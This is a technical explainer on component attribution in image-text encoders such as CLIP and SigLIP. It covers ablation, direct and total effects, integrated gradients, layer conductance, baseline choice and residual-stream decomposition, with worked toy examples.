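# Explaining which components of image-text models drive their outputs

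## Image-text encoders and what it means for a component to contribute

An image-text encoder is a pair of neural networks, one for pictures and one for text, that together produce a single numerical score for how well a picture and a caption match. The best-known example is CLIP, which OpenAI presented in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021). Google's SigLIP and SigLIP 2 are later models of the same type. People use these encoders to classify photographs, to search image collections by typing a phrase, and to convert pictures into input for language models. Component attribution is the attempt to work out how much of the score comes from each internal part of the encoder.

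### Two encoders, one score

Each network ends in a vector, its embedding. The two embeddings have the same length, so it is possible to compare them directly. Write v for the embedding of the picture and t for that of the text. The similarity score is the cosine of the angle between them:

s = (v · t) / (‖v‖ ‖t‖)

It is 1 when the vectors point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they are opposed.

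Training, not the architecture, puts a photograph of a dog near the word "dog". The training data consists of pictures from the web and the text that came with them (400 million pairs, in CLIP's case). A batch of n pairs gives n² combinations of picture and text, of which n are true matches. Contrastive training raises the scores of the true matches and lowers the rest.

There are two common ways of doing this, which Zhai, Mustafa and colleagues (2023), in *Sigmoid Loss for Language Image Pre-Training*, set side by side. CLIP uses a softmax loss. For picture i the penalty is

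−log [ exp(τ sᵢᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(τ sᵢⱼ) ]

where sᵢⱼ is the score of picture i with caption j and τ is a learned scale. The penalty is small only if the picture's own caption beats all the other captions in the batch. A mirror-image term compares each caption with all the pictures. SigLIP instead treats every combination as its own yes-or-no question, with the penalty −log σ(zᵢⱼ(τ sᵢⱼ + b)). Here σ is the logistic function, zᵢⱼ is 1 for a true match and −1 otherwise, and b is a learned offset. False combinations vastly outnumber true ones, so Zhai and colleagues start τ at 10 and b at −10, which makes the untrained model lean towards "no match" from the first step.

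This difference matters for attribution. Adding the same constant to every score in a batch doesn't change CLIP's loss, so a CLIP score has no natural zero and is meaningful only relative to the scores of other captions. A SigLIP score has a reference point at −b/τ, where the model rates match and non-match as equally likely.

SigLIP 2 (Tschannen, Gritsenko and colleagues, 2025) keeps SigLIP's architecture and sigmoid loss and adds more training tasks. During training, a text decoder learns to write captions and to predict where in the picture a described object lies, but the released model omits this decoder. For the last fifth of training, the image encoder also receives small crops and partly masked pictures, and learns to reproduce the features that a slowly changing copy of itself computes from the full picture. The training data contain 10 billion images with text in 109 languages.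 SigLIP and SigLIP 2 encoders of the same size therefore have the same parts but different weights.

Neither loss involves categories, yet a trained encoder can classify pictures "zero-shot", meaning without further training. The user writes each class name into a template such as "An image of a {class}", runs the results through the text encoder, and picks the class whose embedding has the highest similarity score with the picture. The classifier consists entirely of these text embeddings, so a new set of class names produces a new classifier. Zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, is a common measure in work on components.

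### From patches to embedding

The image encoder is usually a vision transformer, the design that Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020) introduced in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*. It first cuts the picture into square patches. A picture of 224 by 224 pixels with patches 16 pixels wide gives 14 × 14 = 196 patches. A linear map turns each patch into a vector, and the network adds a learned position embedding to record where the patch was. Many models then add one more vector to the sequence, the class token, which starts out the same for every picture. The text encoder is also a transformer, but it takes fragments of words instead of image patches.

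The sequence now goes through a stack of layers, each with two steps:

z′ = z + Attention(LN(z))

z_next = z′ + MLP(LN(z′))

LN is layer normalisation, which rescales a vector to a standard size. Attention moves information between positions, and the MLP (a small two-layer network) works on each position separately. Both steps add their output to what was there before. The running total is called the residual stream, and because it is a sum, it is natural to speak of what each component contributes.

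An attention step consists of several heads working in parallel. At the class token, each head adds a weighted sum Σᵢ αᵢ W zᵢ over all positions i, where the attention weights αᵢ sum to one and W is a matrix belonging to that head. An MLP step consists of neurons. Each neuron has an activation p, which depends on the picture, and a fixed output vector w, and it adds p·w to the stream (Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt, 2024, *Interpreting the Second-Order Effects of Neurons in CLIP*). The "Base" vision transformer has 12 layers, each with 12 heads and 3,072 neurons, for a total of 144 heads and 36,864 neurons. "Large" has 384 heads and 98,304 neurons.

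At the end of the stack the model has to turn a few hundred position vectors into one embedding. CLIP takes the final state of the class token and multiplies it by a matrix P. Since that final state is a running total, the embedding is a sum too, as Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2023) write it in *Interpreting CLIP's Image Representation via Text-Based Decomposition*:

v = P·(starting class token) + Σ P·(attention outputs) + Σ P·(MLP outputs)

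with every term taken at the class-token position. A final layer normalisation complicates this slightly, because its scaling factor depends on the whole sum. The usual remedy is to hold the factor at the value it had for the picture in question.

SigLIP has no class token. It uses an attention-pooling head, a last attention step in which a learned query vector draws on the final states of all the patches. Pham, Hoffmann and colleagues (2026) give the equations in *No Hard Negatives Required*. The head computes attention weights from the query and the patches, takes the weighted sum, and passes it through a small MLP to get v. One reason to drop the class token was to save memory. *Scaling Vision Transformers* (2021) points out that adding the token to 256 patches makes a sequence of 257, which can take up to 50% more memory on hardware that pads sequences to multiples of 128.

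Attention pooling complicates attribution. In a class-token model, whatever a layer adds at the class token reaches the embedding through one fixed matrix. In a model with an attention-pooling head, everything a layer adds passes through the head's attention weights and then a nonlinear MLP, so the embedding no longer splits into a plain sum of layer outputs.

### Three choices before a contribution has a size

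Even with the sum above, we can't say how much layer 9, for example, contributed until the person asking specifies three things.

A component's contribution depends partly on which output is being explained. The output could be a single similarity score, the gap between two captions' scores for the same picture, or accuracy over a whole dataset. Pham and colleagues use the SugarCrepe benchmark, which compares two captions that differ by an added, swapped or replaced word, and the model passes if the true caption scores higher. If a head adds a vector c to the image embedding, its share of one score is proportional to c · t₁, but its share of the gap is proportional to c · (t₁ − t₂), where t₁ and t₂ are the unit-length text embeddings. A head that detects that the image is a photograph may raise both scores equally, and so contribute a lot to each score but nothing to the gap. A component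 can also shift thousands of scores without affecting accuracy, if the same class still scores highest for each image.

A component's contribution also depends on the choice of reference state, because it is the difference between what happened and what would have happened with the component in that state. Ablation sets this state by overwriting the component's activation with a chosen value. Zero-ablation uses zeros, and mean-ablation uses the component's average activation over a dataset. Resample ablation, which McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) used on a language model in *The Hydra Effect*, uses the component's activation on another input.

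A component's measured effect also depends on whether later layers may respond to the change. McGrath and colleagues take their definitions of total and direct effects from the theory of causation, and these apply to any network without feedback loops. The total effect of changing a component is the change in the output when everything downstream recomputes, while the direct effect is the change when every other component stays frozen at its original value. In a class-token model with the normalisation held fixed, replacing a component's output c by c′ has the direct effect P(c′ − c) on the embedding, so one ordinary run of the model is enough to calculate it. Calculating total effects requires a new run for every component.

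Papers use the term "indirect effect" differently. McGrath and colleagues use it for the part of a component's effect that travels only through other components, whereas Gandelsman and colleagues, in their work on neurons, use it for what this report calls the total effect.

### A model with three components

A toy model, extended from a smaller one in *The Hydra Effect*, shows how much these choices matter. Three components A, B and C each add a number to the output, so y = a + b + c. The amount of evidence the picture gives for the caption is u.

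- A adds a = u.
- B adds b = 5, whatever the picture.
- C comes after A and adds c = 0.75u − 0.5a, so the more A has supplied, the less C adds.

For a picture with u = 8, the contributions are a = 8, b = 5 and c = 2, and the output is 15. Over the whole dataset, u averages 4, so the average contributions are 4, 5 and 1, and the average output is 10.

If we zero-ablate A and keep C frozen at 2, the output falls from 15 to 7, a direct effect of 8. If we instead recompute C, it rises to 6 and the output falls only to 11, a total effect of 4. C makes up half the loss, which is a small example of self-repair. The table gives the drop in output for every combination.

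| Component | Zero-ablation, direct | Zero-ablation, total | Mean-ablation, direct | Mean-ablation, total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| B | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 |

A is the most important component in the first column and B in the second, but B has a value of zero in the last two. All of these values are correct. B supplies a third of the 15 points, so it helps explain why the score is 15. But B gives every picture the same number of points, so it doesn't help explain why this picture scores 5 points above the average one.

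The direct effects sum to 15 under zero-ablation, which is the output minus the output with everything set to zero, and to 5 under mean-ablation, which is the output minus the average output. This property is called completeness. Integrated gradients, a method that adds up gradients along a path from a baseline to the actual input, has it by construction. The total effects sum to only 11 under zero-ablation and 3 under mean-ablation, because A and C interact and the overlap between them can't be assigned to either one alone.

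### Inputs and components

Attribution can target input tokens, training data or internal components, according to *The Metagame of Interpretability and Meta-Attributions* (Baniecki, Biecek and Fumagalli, 2026). Attribution to inputs identifies which patches of the picture or words of the caption the score depends on, usually as a heat map. Attribution to components identifies which layers, heads, neurons or learned features carried out the computation. The procedure looks the same in both cases: researchers keep some parts, replace the others with baseline values, and compare the outputs.

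But layers, unlike patches, come one after another. Most of the information about a picture passes through layer 3 and then layer 9, so each can have a total effect close to the entire score. Adding these effects across layers counts the same evidence twice. By layer 9, attention has also mixed information from all over the picture into every position, so credit for position 40 at layer 9 is not credit for the 40th patch of the image.

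### Deletion and insertion curves

A common way to test an attribution method's ranking is to remove the parts in that order and measure how the output changes. Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018) proposed this test in *RISE* for the pixels of a picture. The deletion curve plots the probability of the class against the fraction of pixels blanked out, from most important to least. A good ranking makes the probability drop sharply early on, so a smaller area under the curve is better. The insertion curve starts from an empty picture and restores pixels in the same order, so a larger area is better.

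Defining "empty" again means choosing a reference state. Petsiuk and colleagues replace deleted pixels with a constant value but insert pixels into a blurred copy of the picture, because an oval region on a plain canvas can make a classifier predict "balloon".

The same procedure works on components. Delete those of the toy model by zero-ablation, letting C recompute, and join the points with straight lines:

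| Order | Output during deletion | Area | Output during insertion | Area |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 15, 11, 6, 0 | 8.17 | 0, 8, 13, 15 | 9.50 |
| B, A, C | 15, 10, 6, 0 | 7.83 | 0, 5, 13, 15 | 8.50 |

The ranking with B first scores better on the deletion test, and the ranking with A first scores better on the insertion test. When A is deleted, C is still in place and partly compensates for the loss. When A is inserted, C is not yet present, so A gets full credit. Because the two tests measure the same components in the presence of different other components, neither area is conclusive on its own. There is also a separate dispute about whether deletion tests can be trusted at all.

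*Deletion and Insertion Tests in Regression Models* (Hama, Mase and Owen, 2022) extends the test to outputs that do not start or end near zero. It measures area from the straight line joining the two ends of the curve instead of from the horizontal axis. In a purely additive model, where removing one part never changes what another part adds, the curve for a random deletion order follows that line on average, and ranking parts by the size of their contributions gives the best area. The toy model would be additive if C stayed fixed at 2. Deleting A, B and C in that order would then take the output from 15 to 7, 2 and 0, and the area under the curve would be 5.5, compared with 7.5 under the line. When C can respond, none of the six deletion orders gives an area below 7.83.

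## Integrated gradients and layer conductance

Measuring total effects takes a separate run of the model for every component, and a "Large" vision transformer has almost 100,000 neurons. Gradients take far less computation because one backward pass gives the derivative of the output with respect to every activation. Multiplying each derivative by its activation gives a rough estimate of that activation's contribution, and the estimate is exact if the model is purely linear.

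Assigning credit by the derivative can be badly wrong in a neural network. Take F(x) = min(2x, 1), which rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 0.5 and then stays at 1. At x = 1 the function has saturated, so its derivative is zero and x gets no credit, even though setting x to 0 would lower the output from 1 to 0. Much the same happens in a classifier that already gives its answer a probability near 1, because small changes to the picture barely change its output.

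### Integrated gradients

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, avoid this problem by collecting gradients all the way from a baseline to the actual input. The baseline x′ represents the absence of evidence, and for pictures it is often a black image. The method moves from x′ to x in a straight line and gives input i (the red value of one pixel, say) the credit

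IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

For min(2x, 1) with a baseline of 0, the derivative is 2 on the first half of the line and 0 on the second. The integral is 1, which equals the increase in output.

Completeness follows from the chain rule. When α increases by a small amount dα, input i moves by (xᵢ − x′ᵢ)dα, and the output changes by the sum of these movements, each multiplied by its derivative. Adding up the changes from α = 0 to α = 1 gives

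Σᵢ IGᵢ(x) = F(x) − F(x′)

Sundararajan and colleagues argue for their method from axioms. They distrust tests that alter pictures, because a strange result might come from a bad attribution or from a model that behaves oddly on pictures unlike any in its training data. Besides completeness, they ask for five properties:

- Sensitivity: if the input differs from the baseline in one feature and the outputs differ, that feature gets non-zero credit.
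- Dummy: a feature that the function does not depend on gets zero.
- Linearity: the attributions for a weighted sum of two networks are the weighted sum of their attributions.
- Implementation invariance: two networks that compute the same function get the same attributions.
- Symmetry: two features that play the same role and have the same values get equal credit.

Plain gradients fail sensitivity, as min(2x, 1) shows. DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance propagation pass credit backwards through the network using finite differences. They handle saturation but fail implementation invariance, because the chain rule does not hold for finite differences, so the result depends on the arrangement of the network's intermediate steps.

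The straight line is still a choice, because completeness holds for any path from baseline to input, and different paths divide the same total differently. For min(x₁, x₂), with a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 3), the straight line gives all the credit to x₁, because x₁ is the smaller value at every point after the baseline. The Shapley–Shubik method switches the inputs on one at a time and averages over every order, which gives each input half the credit. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring one answer to the other is somewhat subjective.

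They also claimed that path methods are the only ones to satisfy implementation invariance, dummy, linearity and completeness, citing a theorem from economics about dividing a shared cost. Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn (2022), in *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method*, showed that the claim is false as stated. The economic theorem assumes that costs never fall when demand rises and that nobody pays a negative share, and neither condition holds for neural networks. Lundstrom and colleagues repaired the result by adding an axiom called non-decreasing positivity, under which no input may get negative credit if the output never falls as inputs move from their baseline values to their actual ones. For smooth functions, the only methods that satisfy all the axioms are then averages over monotone paths, along which each input moves only towards its actual value.

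Later papers, including *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023), give further sets of axioms that single out the straight-line path. But *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out that each such proof fixes the class of methods and the path in advance. The axioms make integrated gradients a natural choice among path methods, but they do not specify the baseline.

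### The conductance of a hidden unit

Integrated gradients gives credit to pixels, but all of that credit passes through the hidden layers on its way from the input to the output. Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Yan (2018), in *How Important Is a Neuron?*, measure how much of it flows through each hidden unit. Let y be the activation of one unit. The chain rule splits ∂F/∂xᵢ into one term for each unit in the layer, and the term for y is (∂F/∂y)(∂y/∂xᵢ). Putting this term into the formula for integrated gradients gives the conductance of y for input i:

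Condᵢʸ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) ∫₀¹ (∂F/∂y)(∂y/∂xᵢ) dα

The total conductance of a hidden unit y is the sum of its conductances over all inputs. If a network computes F(x) = min(2x, 1) through a hidden unit y = 2x, and x moves from a baseline of 0 to an input of 1, then ∂y/∂x is 2 and ∂F/∂y is 1 on the first half of the path. On the second half, ∂F/∂y is 0. The unit's conductance is therefore 1, whereas its gradient times activation at x = 1 is 0.

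Taken literally, this formula needs the derivative of every hidden unit with respect to every pixel, and Dhamdhere and colleagues found that their implementation scaled poorly. Shrikumar, Su and Kundaje (2018), in *Computationally Efficient Measures of Internal Neuron Importance*, removed the difficulty with a short proof. On the straight line, xᵢ − x′ᵢ is the rate at which input i changes with α. Summing over inputs therefore gives

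Condʸ(x) = ∫₀¹ (∂F/∂y) (Σᵢ (∂y/∂xᵢ)(dxᵢ/dα)) dα = ∫₀¹ (∂F/∂y)(dy/dα) dα

The pixels have dropped out. What remains is integrated gradients on the hidden layer, along the path that the layer's activations trace as the picture changes from baseline to input. Software approximates the integral with n steps:

Condʸ(x) ≈ Σₖ (∂F/∂y at step k) · (yₖ − yₖ₋₁)

where yₖ is the unit's activation on the picture x′ + (k/n)(x − x′). Each step needs one forward and one backward pass, and the same pass serves every unit in the layer.

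If all information from the input to the output passes through a layer, the conductances of its units sum to F(x) − F(x′). The residual stream after any transformer block meets this condition, but the outputs of a single attention step do not, because the residual stream also carries information around that step. The conductances of one block's heads can therefore sum to much less than F(x) − F(x′), or to more.

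Two of the guarantees for pixels weaken inside the network. Pixels move in a straight line, but a hidden unit can rise and then fall, as Lundstrom and colleagues note. Suppose the output is h₁h₂, and that as the picture changes, h₁ first rises from 0 to 2, then h₂ rises from 0 to 1, and finally h₁ falls back to 1, leaving the output at 1. The unit h₂ gets a credit of 2 because it rose while h₁ was 2. The unit h₁ gets no credit for its rise, because h₂ was then 0, and −1 for its fall, which lowered the output by 1. So h₁ gets negative credit overall, even though it finished above its baseline and a higher h₁ never lowers the output. The repaired uniqueness theorem excludes this kind of result, so it does not identify conductance as the unique method.

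Implementation invariance is also weaker for conductance, because two networks can compute the same function through different hidden activations, and their conductances will then differ. Shrikumar and colleagues list implementation invariance among the properties that conductance inherits, but it holds only if the hidden activations stay the same. An attribution to internal parts has to depend on the implementation to some extent because it describes that implementation.

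### Tests against ablation

Dhamdhere and colleagues tested conductance on Inception, a convolutional image classifier, with 100 pictures from ImageNet. Their components were filters, each of which detects one pattern anywhere in the picture. For each picture, they ablated the ten filters with the highest conductance one at a time and compared the drops in the score with the conductances. The correlation was 0.79. When they repeated the procedure with other measures, the correlation was 0.07 for raw activation and 0.49 for internal influence, which integrates ∂F/∂y but does not account for how far y moved.

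Gradient times activation did best, at 0.92. Dhamdhere and colleagues consider that comparison unfair, since ablating one filter at a time is close to taking a gradient. If they are right, the test can't show that conductance is better than gradient times activation, which is simpler. Conductance did better in their other tests. Ablating an average of 3.7 high-conductance filters, out of 5,484, changed the predicted label, while ablating the top ten by internal influence changed it for only 5 of the 100 pictures. In four tasks with five classes each, simple classifiers built on ten filters chosen by conductance averaged 82% accuracy, compared with 76% for filters chosen by gradient times activation.

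In a small network that recognizes handwritten digits, Shrikumar and colleagues took the 10% of neurons in a layer whose activations differed most from the baseline, reset them all to their baseline values, and compared the change in the output with the sum of those neurons' scores. In the second convolutional layer, conductance was off by 256 on average and DeepLIFT by 146. Gradient times difference from baseline, which needs only one gradient, was off by 255. Integration therefore didn't reduce the error in this test, though Shrikumar and colleagues warn that gradient times difference from baseline will do worse where units saturate.

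Lundstrom and colleagues ranked units in ResNet-152, a deeper convolutional classifier, by average conductance. In an early convolutional layer, deleting units from the highest-ranked down quickly destroyed accuracy, while deleting them from the lowest-ranked up preserved it better than random deletion did. In the second-to-last layer, the order of deletion made little difference.

They also restricted the sum over inputs to one region of a picture, so that a unit's score counts only the credit from that region. In a photograph of two traffic lights, they deleted the 1% of units in a convolutional layer that scored highest for the region around the right-hand light. The model's confidence barely changed, from 0.98 to above 0.99, and the pixel attributions moved to the left-hand light. The deleted units evidently mattered to how the model used the right-hand light, but the model did not need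 them to recognise the picture.

### Why conductances do not rank layers

All these tests compare units within a layer or individual filters across the network. To measure the importance of layer 9 as a whole, researchers also have to combine hundreds of thousands of values into one, because conductance software returns a value for every entry of the layer's activation. *Layer Attribution*, in the documentation for the open-source attribution library Captum, describes this output.

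Summing the signed conductances at each layer does not distinguish the layers, because the totals are all equal. All the information about the picture passes through the residual stream after every block, so by completeness the conductances there always sum to F(x) − F(x′).

A common way to give layers different scores is to drop the signs of the conductance values. For example, *Model-Specific Task Similarity for Vision-Language Model Selection via Layer Conductance* (Yang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) scores each block by its mean absolute conductance over all entries. However, these scores can differ for reasons unrelated to importance.

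Cancellation between units can raise a layer's mean absolute conductance, as in a network with one input, x, and two hidden layers. The first layer has two units, h₁ = 2x and h₂ = −x. The second has one unit, g = h₁ + h₂, and the output is F = g. As x goes from 0 to 1, h₁ has a conductance of 2, h₂ of −1 and g of 1. The conductances in each layer sum to 1, but their mean absolute value is 1.5 in the first layer and 1 in the second. The first layer's value is higher only because h₁ and h₂ partly cancel out. With h₁ = 101x and h₂ = −100x, it would be 100.5, and the network would still compute F = x.

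The score also depends on the coordinates in which a layer stores its information. Suppose we rotate h₁ and h₂ into p = (h₁ + h₂)/√2 and q = (h₂ − h₁)/√2, and the next layer computes g = √2·p. The network still computes the same function, but now p has a conductance of 1 and q has a conductance of 0.

| Layer | Conductances | Signed sum | Mean absolute conductance |
|---|---|---|---|
| First, storing h₁ and h₂ | 2, −1 | 1 | 1.5 |
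| First, storing p and q | 1, 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Second, storing g | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The first layer ranks above the second in one version and below it in the other. Width also affects the mean. If the second layer held two units that each carried half of g, its mean would fall from 1 to 0.5. Summing absolute values instead of averaging them would remove the effect of width, but not the effects of cancellation and rotation. Mean absolute conductance is safer for comparing the same layer of the same model on two sets of pictures, because the width and coordinates stay fixed.

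Averaging over positions causes another problem in models with a class token. CLIP's image encoder uses only the class token after the last block, so the patch positions there can't affect the output and their conductance is zero. With 196 patches, 196 of the 197 positions contribute zero to the last block's mean. Patches one block earlier can still affect the output through the last block's attention.

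A small case shows how this can reverse a ranking. Suppose there are four patches and a class token, with one number at each position:

| Block | Class token | Patches | Signed sum | Mean absolute, all positions | Absolute, class token only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second to last | 0.6 | 0.6, −0.4, 0.5, −0.3 | 1 | 0.48 | 0.6 |
| Last | 1 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 1 | 0.2 | 1 |

The last block scores lower than the other block when the average covers all positions, and higher when it covers only the class token. This reversal requires some cancellation among the patches. Without it, the two blocks would tie on the average over all positions. SigLIP's attention-pooling head reads every patch after the last block, so SigLIP does not have these forced zeros. If a CLIP model's last block scores lower than a SigLIP model's, the difference may come from how the models read out the embedding.

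### Crediting what each layer adds

Layers can receive different shares of a single total if each gets credit only for what it adds. In a class-token model, the final residual stream is r = r₀ + Δ₁ + … + Δ_L, where r₀ is the starting class token and Δₗ is what block l added to it. Let G be the part of the model that turns r into the similarity score. The share of block l is

Sₗ = ∫₀¹ ∇G(r(α)) · (dΔₗ/dα) dα

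This is conductance at the final residual stream, divided according to which block added each part. The shares sum to F(x) − F(x′), again by the chain rule, and the share of r₀ is zero because r₀ is the same for every image. The same formula divides a block's share among its heads and its MLP. For SigLIP, r must include every patch position and G must include the attention-pooling head, and the initial patch vectors then also receive a share.

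The three-component model used earlier to define ablation illustrates what this division includes and omits. Its output is a + b + c, where a = u, b = 5 and c = 0.75u − 0.5a. As u increases from a baseline of 0 to 8, the output increases from 5 to 15.

| Component | Share of the final sum | Conductance where the component writes |
|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 4 |
| B | 0 | 0 |
| C | 2 | 2 |
| Sum | 10 | 6 |

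A gets 8 in the first column because a rose by 8. It gets 4 in the second because C, which takes a as input, cancels half of that rise. The shares equal the direct effects of setting the components back to their baseline values, and the conductances equal the total effects. The match is exact only because the model is linear, but the distinction holds generally. Only the shares sum to the change in the output, because they leave out A's effect on C.

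*IG-Lens* (Nguyen, 2026) makes a similar trade-off for language models. It draws a path from a baseline through the hidden states of successive layers and credits each layer with the integral of the gradient along the segment that ends at it. This integral equals the difference between the values at the segment's ends, so by default the method computes it without gradients. A layer's credit is therefore the rise in the predicted word's probability when the model's final readout is applied to that layer's state instead of the previous layer's.

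When Llama 3.2 1B, a small language model, answered that the capital of Vietnam is Hanoi, the last layer received credit for 0.59 of the probability of the second half of "Hanoi". Nguyen acknowledges that these credits exclude a layer's effects through later attention and MLP steps. Nguyen proposes checking the results with ablation but does not report doing so.

Layer conductances do not add up across layers because each layer's conductances already sum to the total, so adding up 12 layers gives 12 times the total. Nguyen instead writes that it is because each layer has its own baseline, but that is not quite the reason, since the hidden baselines all come from running the model on the same baseline input.

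### Choosing a baseline

The right-hand side of the completeness equation contains F(x′), so changing the baseline changes the quantity to be explained. For min(2x, 1) at x = 1, x receives a credit of 1 with a baseline of 0, 0.5 with a baseline of 0.25, and 0 with a baseline of 0.5.

Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline that contains no signal and has an output near zero, such as a black image for object recognition. An output near zero isn't sufficient, because a picture of a microscope with a tiny adversarial change can also score zero for "elephant", and attributions computed from that baseline would partly reflect the adversarial change.

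Even a black image is not clearly a neutral baseline for an image-text encoder. It has an embedding like any other picture, and it may well match "a photo of the night sky" better than many real photographs. Since CLIP's scores have no natural zero, an attribution always explains how much better or worse the picture matches the caption than the baseline does.

A black baseline also gives no credit to black parts of the picture, because the factor xᵢ − x′ᵢ is zero there. A blackbird's black feathers get no credit, however much the model relies on them. Lundstrom and colleagues list several remedies from earlier work, including using random noise or a blurred picture as the baseline, averaging the results from a black and a white baseline, and averaging over many training pictures. With an average over baselines, the attributions sum to F(x) minus the average output on the baselines. A blurred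 copy keeps the colours and rough layout, so credit goes mostly to fine detail. If the model recognises a sunset by its colours, a blurred baseline will leave little to attribute.

In *Understanding the Vulnerability of CLIP to Image Compression*, Chen, Namboodiri and Padget (2023) investigated why JPEG compression makes CLIP misclassify pictures, so they used the original picture as the baseline and the compressed one as the input. The output they attributed was the classification loss, −log of the probability that CLIP gives the true label. For one picture of a truck, heavy compression cut that probability from 0.09 to 0.03, which raised the loss by 1.10, and the attributions summed to 1.05. The attributions show which pixels are responsible for the damage done by compression, but they don't explain why CLIP would classify any picture as a truck.

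The close match between the two sums shows that the numerical integration was accurate. Chen and colleagues regard it as a sign that integrated gradients works well for CLIP, but every path method satisfies completeness, including those that would distribute the credit quite differently over the pixels.

Attributing a score to the picture and the caption together requires a baseline for each. For text, Sundararajan and colleagues replace the word vectors with zeros. No real text produces such an input, but they argue that training tends to give unimportant words small vectors. An empty caption seems more natural, but it needs care with CLIP, which reads its text embedding from a marker at the end of the caption. In an empty caption, that marker comes right after the start marker, so a straight line from the empty caption to a real one would gradually turn the end marker into a word. Sundararajan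 and colleagues avoid this problem in their translation example by keeping the start and end markers and setting only the words to zero.

Conductance gets its hidden baseline by running the model on the baseline input. Applying integrated gradients directly to a hidden layer, along a straight line, requires choosing a hidden baseline by hand. Zero is a bad choice for the final embedding v because the cosine depends only on direction. The cosine is undefined at zero and constant along the rest of the line to v, so there is no change in the score to attribute, while the gradients grow without limit near zero.

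In *LIG*, Suzuki, Hino and Murata (2026) compared hidden baselines within single layers of BERT, a text encoder. They attributed each token's new state to the layer's input tokens in two ways, once across the whole layer and once through the attention step and the MLP separately, and looked for baselines that made the two results agree. The attention baseline mattered most, and the MLP baseline had little effect. The best attention baseline replaced every token with the one whose new state was being explained. Under that baseline, a token's credit for its own new state is zero by definition, so they estimated this credit separately and then rescaled all the credits to restore completeness. Agreement between the two results shows that a baseline gives consistent attributions, but not that those attributions correctly describe what the layer does.

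### Steps and cost

Integrated gradients needs enough steps to capture changes in the gradient. For min(2x, 1), taking the gradient at the end of each of 5 equal steps gives x a credit of 0.8, and 25 steps give 0.96. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually bring the sum of the credits within 5% of F(x) − F(x′), although they used 100 to 1,000 for a translation model. They advise checking the sum every time and adding steps if the gap is too large. Captum uses 50 steps by default for layer conductance and can report the gap. The check requires signed values, because absolute values have no known total to compare with. Individual units' values can still be inaccurate when the gap is small, because errors with opposite signs cancel in the sum.

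The amount of computation grows with the number of pictures and steps. It also grows with the number of outputs, because each caption needs its own backward pass. Captum's layer conductance handles one layer at a time, so profiling the 12 blocks of a "Base" encoder at 50 steps takes about 600 forward and backward passes per picture and caption. Saving all 12 blocks' activations and gradients during each pass would reduce this to about 50. In Shrikumar and colleagues' digit experiment, conductance took 564 seconds with 10 steps and 1,083 seconds with 100, compared with 15 seconds for DeepLIFT, though they attribute part of the gap to inefficient batching. Yang and colleagues needed about 11.2 hours to compute conductances for 48 models with a single target image per task.

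## Splitting the image embedding into layers, heads and patches

CLIP's image embedding is a sum of vectors that the model's layers and heads add to the class token. A single forward pass is therefore enough to compute the direct effects of these components for every caption, whereas conductance needs dozens of passes for each one. In 2023, Gandelsman and colleagues used this sum to find which parts of the image encoder supply the embedding's content and what kind each part supplies.

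### Unrolling the residual stream

The image embedding v is the matrix P times the final class token. That token is the sum of the starting class token and the outputs of every attention step and MLP, so v is the sum of P times each of these. Each term has the same number of dimensions as a text embedding t, and its dot product with t is its contribution to v · t.

The attention terms split further. Each is a sum over heads, and each head's output is a weighted sum over positions, so the smallest piece is

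c(i, l, h) = P αᵢ W LN(zᵢ)

for position i, layer l and head h, where αᵢ and W belong to that head and zᵢ is the state of position i when it enters the layer. The "Large" model with patches 14 pixels wide has 257 positions, 24 layers and 16 heads, which makes 98,688 such vectors. Adding them up over positions gives the contribution of a head. Adding them up over layers and heads gives the contribution of a position, from which a later section builds maps of the picture.

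These are direct effects, so a head in layer 22 gets full credit for what it adds, even though earlier layers helped produce the attention weights and position states it uses.

### Layer normalisation

The normalisation at the entrance to each attention step and MLP causes no difficulty, because the decomposition concerns only what these steps put out. The one between the last layer and P does. For a class-token state x, it computes

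LN(x) = γ(x − μ)/√(σ² + ε) + β

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the entries of x, γ and β are learned vectors, and ε is a small constant. Gandelsman and colleagues record μ and σ during the forward pass and treat them as fixed. The factor γ/√(σ² + ε) then multiplies every term alike, so they absorb it into P. The remainder, β − μγ/√(σ² + ε), belongs to no component in particular. They divide it equally among all the vectors c(i, l, h), so each of the 384 heads in "Large" receives 1/384 of it.

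The equal division is a convention. Since x is a sum of components, its mean μ is the sum of their means, so subtracting each component's own mean from it would work equally well. Peng, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Representation-Level Counterfactual Calibration for Debiased Zero-Shot Recognition*, use the same division and describe the remainder as the same for every image. Only β is the same for every image, because the model computes μ and σ separately for each one.

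### When removing a positive contribution raises the score

Holding σ fixed keeps the contributions additive, but removing a component would change both σ and the length of v, which the cosine divides by. A small example shows how much the length alone can matter. Three heads add (0.6, 0.1), (0.2, 0.5) and (−0.1, 0.2), and the text embedding is (1, 0). The image embedding is the heads' sum, (0.7, 0.8), which has length 1.06, so the similarity score is 0.7/1.06 = 0.66.

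| Head | Contribution to the dot product | Embedding without it | Cosine without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.6 | (0.1, 0.7) | 0.14 |
| Second | 0.2 | (0.5, 0.3) | 0.86 |
| Third | −0.1 | (0.8, 0.6) | 0.80 |

The second head adds 0.2 to the dot product, yet removing it raises the cosine from 0.66 to 0.86. Removing the third head raises the cosine less, even though that head's contribution to the dot product is negative. The second head's output is mostly perpendicular to the text embedding, so it lengthens the image embedding without turning it towards the caption. For small changes, strengthening a head with output c raises the cosine s only if c · t is greater than s(c · v)/‖v‖. For the second head, the left side is 0.2 and the right side is 0.33.

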